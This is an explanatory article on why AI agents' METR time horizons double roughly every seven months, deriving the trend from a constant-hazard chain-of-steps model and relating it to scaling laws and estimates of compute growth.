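# Deriving exponential growth in AI agents' time horizons from steadily falling per-step error rates

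## What is a time horizon, and what is the argument about its growth?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. An agent here is a language model that a program equips with tools, such as a command line, and runs in a loop until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

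One possible explanation for this steady doubling requires little more than arithmetic. If a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any step fails the whole task, then an agent that fails half as often at each step can complete a chain roughly twice as long. If each new generation of models cuts the failure rate by the same factor, the length an agent can complete grows by the same factor each time, which is exponential growth. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, set out the chain-of-steps part of this argument soon after METR published its results, and noted that a steady halving of the failure rate would account for the steady doubling.

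### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts from a set of automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. One of the short tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer.

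Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then attempt the tasks while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), so that one very slow person does not dominate the figure. Many tasks never yield a usable time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalyzed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report about four human attempts per task and expert estimates for 29% of the tasks.

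The calculation excludes failed human attempts. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the founding paper, defended this choice in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. He said people fail because they don't know a particular tool, get bored, or quit early to move on to a task that pays a bonus, and that these failures reveal little about the task.

The agent's turn comes next. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a graded score, they set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. To these results they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In its simplest form the curve is

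p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The fit finds the h and β that best match the agent's record. The equation is easier to read as odds: the odds of success are (h/t)^β to 1. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds by the same number, and the slope fixes what that number is.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, its odds of success are 60 divided by the task length in minutes.

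| Task length | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

An agent's horizon at a given success rate is the task length at which it succeeds that often. The imaginary agent's 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a slope of 2, the curve would drop more sharply, and the 80% horizon would rise to 30 minutes while the 50% horizon stayed the same. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon in general as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The imaginary agent's horizons are close to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Ord cites METR's estimates for that model as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

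Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. When METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better. Estimates of very long horizons are even less reliable, because few tasks are long enough to constrain the curve there. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

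The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average over tasks that differ a good deal in how hard they are for the agent, so the agent doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each task of that length. For example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

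### What task length measures

Task length is the time a task takes a person, not the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for eight hours. It also does not mean that the agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in a day, because METR's contractors have no prior familiarity with the tasks they are timed on. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

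In the arithmetical explanation, human time matters because it stands in for the number of demanding steps in a task, which nobody has counted. Rein offered a similar intuition, "the number of actions that are required", but called it hard to pin down and "mushy". For example, one of METR's harder tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old scrambling algorithm. It takes people a long time, but Rein thought the difficulty lay more in expertise than in a long series of actions. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take a competent person the same couple of minutes, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, since other benchmarks already test it, and hopes that what remains is closer to agency.

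Human time is an imperfect proxy for the number of demanding steps in a task. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each METR task for AI directly from which agents solved it, and compared that with human time. Over most of the range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. It would rise a lot there if human time closely tracked the number of demanding steps. Because of this plateau, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

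The timings are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise affects individual horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

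METR also restricts what counts as a single task. It regards solving a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work can easily be split among a thousand people or copies of a model working in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This restriction suits the chain argument because a bad early fix can ruin all the work that depends on it, whereas a wrong answer to one math problem doesn't affect the others.

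### The terms of the argument

A *step* is a part of a task that must succeed for the whole task to succeed. The modeller chooses the size of a step and may divide an hour's work into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps. The *per-step error rate*, ε, is the probability that an agent fails a given step, and therefore the task. Mistakes that the agent notices and corrects do not count as failures.

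Because ε depends on the size of the step, it is often easier to use the *hazard rate*, which does not. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per minute of task length, given that the agent has not already failed. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. Ord proposes that the hazard rate is the same at every point of every task, an assumption called the *constant-hazard model*. Under this model, the agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's *half-life* by analogy with radioactive decay. The half-life equals the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its hazard rate is about 1.2% per minute, which is equivalent to an ε of about 11% for ten-minute steps.

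The logistic curve and the constant-hazard model can agree on the 50% horizon and still differ at other task lengths. At two hours, the logistic curve in the table above gives 33%, while the constant-hazard model gives 25%.

The *doubling time* is the calendar time in which the horizon of the best models doubles, and the *halving time* is the calendar time in which their error rate halves. Under the chain argument, as Ord observes, a hazard rate that halves every seven months gives a horizon that doubles every seven months, whether the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, 80% or any other.

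### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A task is a chain of steps, and the number of steps is proportional to the task's length.
2. Every step must succeed for the task to succeed.
3. Steps fail independently of one another, and all at the same rate.
4. That rate falls by a constant factor with each generation of models.
5. Generations arrive at regular intervals.

Therefore the time horizon grows exponentially with calendar time.

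Premises 2 and 3, together with the picture of a chain in premise 1, are mathematical idealisations that amount to the constant-hazard model. They need not be exactly true, and Ord claims only that "something like this appears to be roughly true or stochastically true". Premise 2 allows for agents going back and correcting themselves, because ε counts only the errors that make the whole task fail. This means that ε measures two abilities at once, avoiding mistakes and recovering from them, and both can change between models. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. They attributed 12 of the GPT-4 failures to repeating actions that had already failed, but only 2 of o1's.

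Premise 3 is harder to defend. If every step failed at the same rate, an agent would have roughly the same chance of success on all tasks of equal length. But GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks of around two hours and consistently fails at others. The idealisation might still hold on average across many tasks, or within each individual task.

The other premises are empirical claims. Premise 1 includes the assumption that the time a human needs for a task rises in proportion to the number of steps at which an agent can fail, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch already casts some doubt on this. Premises 4 and 5 concern the history of AI development. The argument needs only their combined result, that the error rate has a steady halving time. If generations came half as often but each improved the error rate by the square of the usual factor, the horizon would follow the same trend.

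The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which assumes that the error rate falls by a steady proportion over time. The first three premises only show that such a fall would produce a steady proportional rise in task length. They could still hold if the error rate fell by a constant amount or leveled off at some floor, but the conclusion would then be false. The proportional fall therefore needs its own explanation.

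## How does a constant-factor fall in error become exponential growth in task length?

If the five premises hold, a few lines of algebra give the growth rate of the time horizon. The same algebra also gives further predictions and shows a limit on how much the argument can explain by itself.

### From error rate to task length

Take a task of n steps and an agent with a per-step error rate of ε. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − ε, through two with probability (1 − ε)², and through all n with probability (1 − ε)^n. Its horizon at a success rate of q is the number of steps at which that probability has dropped to q:

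(1 − ε)^n = q

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln q, and dividing by ln(1 − ε) gives

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

n is positive because q and 1 − ε are both less than 1, which makes both logarithms negative. For example, an agent that fails 10% of steps has a 50% horizon of ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 steps. It completes 53% of six-step tasks and 48% of seven-step tasks.

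For small errors there is a simpler form. The logarithm of 1 − ε is then almost exactly −ε (for an error of 1% it is −0.01005), so

n ≈ −ln q / ε

At a success rate of 50%, −ln q is about 0.693, so the horizon is about 0.693 divided by the error rate. Dividing the error rate by some number therefore multiplies the horizon by the same number.

Now suppose that each generation of models multiplies the error by a constant factor r, which is less than 1. If generation 0 has an error of ε₀, generation g has an error of ε₀r^g, and its horizon is

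n ≈ (−ln q / ε₀) × (1/r)^g

The part in the first brackets is the horizon of generation 0. Each later generation multiplies the horizon by 1/r, so it grows exponentially. For example, the horizon doubles with each generation if the error halves, and lengthens by 43% if the error falls by 30%.

To convert generations into calendar time, suppose that a new one arrives every G months. The error then halves every

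G × ln 2 / ln(1/r) months

and, by the inverse proportion, the horizon doubles over the same period. The doubling time of the horizon therefore equals the halving time of the error. The values of r and G matter only in combination. Halving the error every seven months, cutting it by 30% every 3.6 months and quartering it every 14 months all double the horizon every seven months. In its January 2026 update, METR put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. If the premises are right, the error rate of the best models has also halved about every 196 days.

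The table below follows an agent whose error rate starts at 10% and halves with each generation.

| Generation | Error rate | 50% horizon, exact | 50% horizon, approximate | Approximation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 steps | 6.9 steps | 5.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 13.5 steps | 13.9 steps | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 27.4 steps | 27.7 steps | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 55.1 steps | 55.5 steps | 0.6% |

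The approximation is about 0.35 steps too high in every row, which matters less as the horizon lengthens. Each time the error halves, the exact horizon slightly more than doubles, growing by factors of 2.05, 2.03 and 2.01. The approximation is much less accurate for larger errors. When the error falls from 80% to 40%, the exact horizon more than triples, from 0.43 steps to 1.36.

### Why the size of a step does not matter

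That tripling comes from choosing steps that are too big for the agent, and is not a prediction that weak agents improve unusually fast. The hazard rate, which does not depend on the choice of step, shows this.

Let λ be the hazard rate per minute of task length, and divide a task of t minutes into n equal steps. If the steps are short, the agent fails each one with probability of about λt/n, and it completes the task with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the steps get shorter and more numerous, this expression approaches e^(−λt), the formula for radioactive decay. Setting it equal to q and solving for t gives the horizon in minutes:

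t = −ln q / λ

This has the same form as the approximate result for steps, but it is exact, so a hazard rate that falls by a constant factor produces exponential growth in task length from the weakest agent to the strongest.

An agent's error on a step of s minutes is 1 − e^(−λs), where λ is the hazard per minute. The hazard per step, λs, is 1.61 when the error is 80% and 0.51 when it is 40%. Halving an error this large therefore requires cutting the hazard more than threefold, so the horizon more than triples.

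The growth rate doesn't depend on the step size, as long as that size is reasonable. Suppose one model has a half-life of an hour and its successor a half-life of two hours. With ten-minute steps, the error falls from 10.9% to 5.6% and the horizon rises from 6 steps to 12. With one-minute steps, the error falls from 1.15% to 0.58% and the horizon rises from 60 steps to 120. In both cases, the error roughly halves and the horizon doubles. Ord points out that, under a constant hazard, an agent has the same chance of completing an hour's work however one divides it, even into steps of different lengths.

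### Shrinking gains in accuracy, steady gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same relation in terms of step accuracy, p, which is 1 − ε. Their Proposition 1 gives the horizon at a success rate of s as

H = ⌈ln s / ln p⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. They assume that accuracy is the same at every step, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never corrects itself, so that any error ruins the task. They offer these assumptions for illustration only, and their own experiments contradict the first.

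Sinha and colleagues argue that a small gain in step accuracy lengthens the horizon much more when accuracy is already high. They were responding to the suggestion that further spending on models isn't worthwhile, because each new model costs far more to train than the last while scores on short questions rise by less each time. By the formula, going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, and going from 98% to 99% adds about 35. At high accuracies, the number of steps gained per point of accuracy grows with the inverse square of the remaining error.

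They also worked out what step accuracy a steadily doubling horizon requires. If the 50% horizon starts at one step and has doubled t times, it is 2^t steps long, and the accuracy must be

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

| Doublings | 50% horizon | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 steps | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 2 | 4 steps | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
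| 3 | 8 steps | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 4 | 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 6 | 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1,024 steps | 99.93% | 0.07 points |

The gains in the last column shrink towards zero while the horizon keeps doubling. On a test of 1,000 single steps, a model with a 512-step horizon would make about 1.4 mistakes on average, and a model with a 1,024-step horizon about 0.7. A test of that size would rarely be enough to distinguish the two models, although one can do tasks twice as long as the other.

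Task length can grow exponentially while the gains in per-step accuracy shrink, but shrinking gains don't guarantee exponential growth. For the horizon to keep doubling, each gain after the first few doublings has to be about half the one before. If accuracy levelled off at 99%, the gains would also shrink, but the 50% horizon would never exceed 69 steps.

If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of fixed length k succeeds with probability p^k, which is a power of the accuracy and not an exponential function of it. For a fixed success rate c, the feasible length is log c / log p, which rises faster than linearly as p improves. Sinha and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic, meaning that the length grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The growth is exponential in time only if the error falls exponentially in time. The relation between accuracy and length is easy to misdescribe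 as exponential. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, a forum post that makes the same economic case as Sinha and colleagues, originally overstated the mathematics, and a commenter, nostalgebraist, corrected it.

Whether progress seems to be slowing therefore depends on which quantity someone cares about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as little of it as possible to be wrong. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable failure rate. The first will eventually see little difference between a cutting-edge model and a cheap one, because neither can get more than 100% of the work right, while the second will see the difference grow.

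Suppose, for example, that two developers both start with a per-step error rate of 10%, and that one halves it every seven months and the other every fourteen. After 28 months their error rates are 0.6% and 2.5%, and after 56 months they are 0.04% and 0.6%. Between those two dates, the gap in error rate narrows from 1.9 percentage points to 0.6, while the gap in horizon widens from 83 steps to about 1,660.

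### The pessimistic reading of the same formula

This formula was best known as an argument that language models would fail before anyone used it to explain rapid progress. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, had been making the argument in talks since at least 2023. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) applied it to autoregressive models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

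Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculated that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would halve about every 700 tokens, which is still only a page or two of text.

LeCun agrees with Sinha and colleagues about the algebra, but they hold different things fixed. LeCun fixes the error rate, e, so the chance of success goes to zero as the answer gets longer. Sinha and colleagues fix the chance of success, so the feasible length goes to infinity as e falls. Halving e is hard work and only doubles the length a model can manage, but a doubling per halving is enough for exponential growth if the halvings keep coming. The formula doesn't determine whether they will, so LeCun's claim that the problem is not fixable needs a separate argument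 that e cannot keep falling.

His argument is also more persuasive for tokens than for larger steps, because people easily assume that every wrong token is fatal. Miranda accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that errors are equally likely at every step, independent and impossible to recover from. He proposes a model that can move between being on track and off track, with some chance of recovery at every step. If such a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step it is on track, and a 10% chance of returning at each step it is off track, it is on track about 91% of the time in the long run. Its success rate never falls to 50%, however long the task, so it has no half-life. Miranda expects recovery to matter most when a model works with a verifier, such as a program that checks each line of a mathematical proof and rejects invalid ones.

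Real agents fail more often on longer tasks, so some of their mistakes must be unrecoverable, and ε is the per-step rate of only those mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on a fraction m of its steps and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes, then ε = m(1 − c). An agent that makes mistakes on 10% of steps and repairs 90% of them has an ε of 1% and a 50% horizon of 69 steps. Its horizon doubles to 138 steps if it either lowers its mistake rate to 5% or raises its repair rate to 95%, because either change halves the rate of unrepaired mistakes.

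Language models that write one token at a time have since reached horizons of many hours on METR's tasks. Either their fatal errors per token have become extremely rare, or the assumptions behind the pessimistic reading are wrong for these systems. Either way, the prediction that such models are doomed has failed so far, but this isn't evidence for the formula, because the formula fits both readings.

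### What else the derivation predicts

The horizon at any success rate q is −ln q / λ, and only the hazard rate λ changes from model to model. If λ halves, the 50%, 80%, 99% and 99.9% horizons all double. Ord gives the ratio between the horizons at success rates p and q as ln p / ln q, which does not depend on λ. The table applies this to an agent with a half-life of one hour. Its last column assumes a doubling time of seven months and shows how long after the 50% horizon reaches a given length the horizon at the higher success rate reaches it.

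| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the half-life is 1 hour | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes | 11 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 52 seconds | 43 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | 66 months |

Beyond 99% reliability, each additional nine divides the horizon by ten and adds nearly two years to the wait for agents that can handle tasks of a given length. People who need an almost perfectly reliable agent have more reason to be discouraged by these fixed proportions than encouraged by the doubling time.

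The prediction of equal doubling times has some support. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. This is only a weak test of the chain argument, because many other models of success rates make the same prediction. In METR's logistic curve, for example, the 80% horizon is also a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon if the slope β stays the same from one AI model to the next. Equal doubling times show that the success curve has kept roughly the same shape while moving towards longer tasks. The constant-hazard model predicts this and also predicts a specific shape.

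A steadily falling hazard rate also predicts an S-shaped rise in success on tasks of a fixed length. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, doubling the task's length squares the probability of success, as Ord observes, and halving the hazard rate replaces the probability with its square root. Take an eight-hour task and an agent whose half-life starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. Its chance of success starts at 0.4% and rises over the next six doublings to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. Scores on a benchmark of such tasks would stay near zero at first, rise rapidly for two years, and then slowly approach 100%, even though the hazard rate halved every seven months throughout. Fogelson and colleagues derive the same curve, known as a Gompertz function, for benchmark scores as training computation grows.

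### An equivalence, and what it leaves unexplained

The derivation also runs backwards. Rearranging t = −ln q / λ gives

λ = −ln q / t

so if the horizon doubles every seven months, the hazard rate must halve every seven months. Within the constant-hazard model, "the horizon grows exponentially" and "the hazard rate falls exponentially" are the same statement in different units. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, a forum post, makes this equivalence explicit: METR's finding about horizons is, on this model, already a finding about hazard rates.

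This creates a risk of circularity. Suppose METR measures a horizon of one hour for one model and two hours for its successor. Under the constant-hazard model, these horizons imply hazard rates of 1.16% and 0.58% per minute. The halved hazard rate can't then be used to explain the doubled horizon, because both rates were calculated from the horizons and not from observed failures at individual steps.

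Sourbut notes that the equivalence leaves open the main question of why error rates fall steadily, and he draws a comparison with computer chips. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Wright's law says that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost per unit by a similar proportion. If production grows exponentially, Wright's law implies that costs fall exponentially with time, as Moore's law suggests they should. Wright's law also ties costs to something people can measure separately, and it predicts that progress will slow if production does. An explanation of falling error rates would have to connect them to a similar quantity. Sourbut guesses that this quantity is training data, but says he is uncertain.

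The horizons are also consistent with two interpretations of the error rate. The usual one is that an agent slips at random, and might succeed if it tried the same task again. Sourbut instead treats the error rate as the share of all possible subtasks that the agent cannot yet do. An agent that can do 98% of them will complete a task made of 50 randomly chosen subtasks 36% of the time on average, because 0.98^50 is 0.36. But it may always succeed or always fail on a particular task, depending on which subtasks the task contains. Both interpretations lead to (1 − ε)^n, so the derivation holds under either. However, trying again helps only if the agent slips at random, not if it lacks a skill the task requires.

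Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, the same curve of success against task length can arise from hazards that rise, fall or stay constant during each task. More precise horizon measurements therefore would not settle how failures are spread through a task.

The derivation explains the growth in horizons only if the evidence for falling error doesn't come from the horizons themselves. One way to get such evidence is to count failed steps in successive models, on tasks where each step can be checked. Another is to predict the error rate from something developers control, such as the amount of training, before looking at the model's horizon. In either case, the error rate has to fall at the speed that the observed growth implies. An error rate that halved every two years would still produce exponential growth, but it would leave most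 of the observed growth unexplained.

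## Why would the error rate fall by a constant factor each generation?

Three accounts could explain why the error rate falls by a constant factor each generation. The scaling account links the decline to training compute, the coverage account to the range of subtasks a model has had the chance to learn, and the error-tail account to the order in which developers fix failures. Each account depends on some other quantity following a regular pattern, and that quantity is usually easier to check than the error rate.

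### Error as a power of compute

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Better training can remove part of this loss, called the reducible loss. Each time developers multiply the training compute by a given factor, the reducible loss falls by about the same fraction, a relationship called a power law.

Fogelson and colleagues use the power law for loss to derive one for errors. The loss, L, is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If a piece of work needs T correct tokens, and the model's chances on each are independent, it gets them all right with probability e^(−LT). When LT is small, the chance of an error is therefore about LT. The number of tokens stays the same from one model to the next, so the error follows the same power law as the loss:

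ε ∝ C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, which is raw training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. A developer who finds a way to get the same result with half the compute has doubled C. The exponent α sets how quickly errors fall as C grows.

This gives the constant factor that the chain argument needs. If each generation of models has ten times the effective compute of the last, it multiplies the error by 10^(−α), however low the error already is. To put this in calendar time, suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the error has fallen by a factor of g^(αt). Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives the halving time of the error, which is also the doubling time of the horizon:

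doubling time = ln 2 / (α ln g) years

The horizon grows exponentially as long as g and α stay constant. Whether it grows fast enough depends on their values.

### Is the exponent large enough?

Fogelson and colleagues calculate from the loss scaling law that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute. That implies an α of about 0.154, so a generation with ten times the effective compute would make 30% fewer errors. With an illustrative g of 12, the horizon would double in 22 months. A doubling time of seven months would need an α of 0.48, and one of 3.6 months would need 0.93, which would make the error almost inversely proportional to compute.

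The figure of 90 comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. The law gives the reducible loss as A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer divides compute well between parameters and data, both terms shrink together and the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −α, where α = ab/(a + b). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents, 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, give an α of 0.178, so halving the error takes about 49 times the compute.

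Estimates of g vary much more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard puts the growth of raw training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Efficiency gains multiply that figure, but their size is uncertain. Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). A 2024 estimate put the gains at 3 times a year, but it covers only the first stage of training on large amounts of text. Ho's best guess for all of training is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3 times a year, but from the falling price of running models, which is a different quantity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests 16 to 60 times a year, the highest of these estimates.

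The table multiplies each efficiency gain by the 5 times a year for raw compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute growth, g | Doubling time if halving the error takes 90× compute | Doubling time if it takes 49× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 23 months | 20 months |
| 3× | 15× | 20 months | 17 months |
| 10× | 50× | 14 months | 12 months |
| 60× | 300× | 9 months | 8 months |

Even the highest estimate gives a doubling time longer than the seven months METR first reported. Effective compute would have to grow by a factor of about 2,200 a year with the original exponents, or 790 with the corrected ones, for the loss law alone to produce a seven-month doubling time.

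The bottom row is also the least suitable for this purpose. MIRI measured how much less compute later models needed to reach a level that others had already reached. Some of those models were distilled, meaning they learned from the outputs of larger models, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger models. Ho points out in a review for Epoch AI that distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't produce a higher one. The error rate of the best models depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from.

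It is also unclear whether g is a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the scale of training and on the reference model. It compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In Ho's account of the results, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute at a budget of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less at a budget 30 times larger. An improvement like this changes the exponent as well as the amount of effective compute. Some of what looks like progress in software therefore comes from using the same software at a larger scale.

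On the middle estimates, the loss law predicts growth at about 35% to 60% of the observed speed. Either much of the growth comes from something other than scaling, or the errors that make agents fail decline faster than the loss.

### Whether next-token loss is the relevant error

There is good reason to doubt that loss and task failure fall together. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the losses of a family of language models on about 10 million tokens of text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but the average came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Many tokens in ordinary text are hard to guess because the writer could reasonably have written something else. An agent writing its own program doesn't have to guess anyone's wording,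 so predicting such tokens better may have little to do with its rate of fatal errors.

A more direct approach is to measure how benchmark accuracy changes with compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with 130 training runs and twelve benchmarks, using models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute:

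−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses where the questions are multiple choice. This is a convenient form for the chain argument. Under the constant-hazard model, success on a task of length t is e^(−λt), so −ln Q equals λt. On a benchmark whose tasks keep the same length, any power law in −ln Q is therefore also a power law in the hazard rate, with the same exponent. Longer chains of steps raise A but leave α alone.

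Krajewski and colleagues also fitted separate exponents for parameters and data. Combined in the same way as the Chinchilla exponents, these give compute exponents from about 0.12 for WebQS (factual questions) to 0.36 for GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Halving −ln Q would take about 330 times the compute on WebQS and 7 times on GSM8K. If effective compute grows 15 times a year, the GSM8K exponent gives a doubling time of 8.5 months, close to the observed doubling time. But HumanEval (short programming problems), which is more similar to METR's tasks, has an exponent of only 0.17, about the same as the exponent for loss, so using accuracy instead of loss does not remove the mismatch for software. However, these models had gone through only the first stage of training, and Krajewski and colleagues note that later stages can change how accuracy responds.

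Their fits also give evidence about whether error might level off at some floor, which would end the growth in horizons. They added a maximum achievable accuracy to the formula. The best-fitting maximum was still 100% for seven of the twelve benchmarks. It was between 90% and 95% for three others, possibly because some questions were mislabeled or ambiguous. They considered the estimates for the remaining two unlikely to be correct. These fits don't suggest that the models themselves have an error floor, but a few percent of bad questions in a benchmark could easily hide a small one.

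### Horizons against training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared time horizons directly with training compute, without using error rates. They needed models that differed in compute but not in method, so they used two families that each came in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the horizon is a power of compute, the models in each family should fall on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the two lines should have the same slope.

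Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They estimated the other time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. When they replaced actual compute with the compute that an efficiently trained model would need to reach the same loss, the share explained rose to 95%.

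The fitted slope is about 0.454. Because the horizon is inversely proportional to the hazard rate, this slope is also an estimate of α, and it is about two and a half times the corrected loss exponent. At that slope, doubling the horizon takes only 4.6 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, almost exactly what METR observed between 2019 and 2025.

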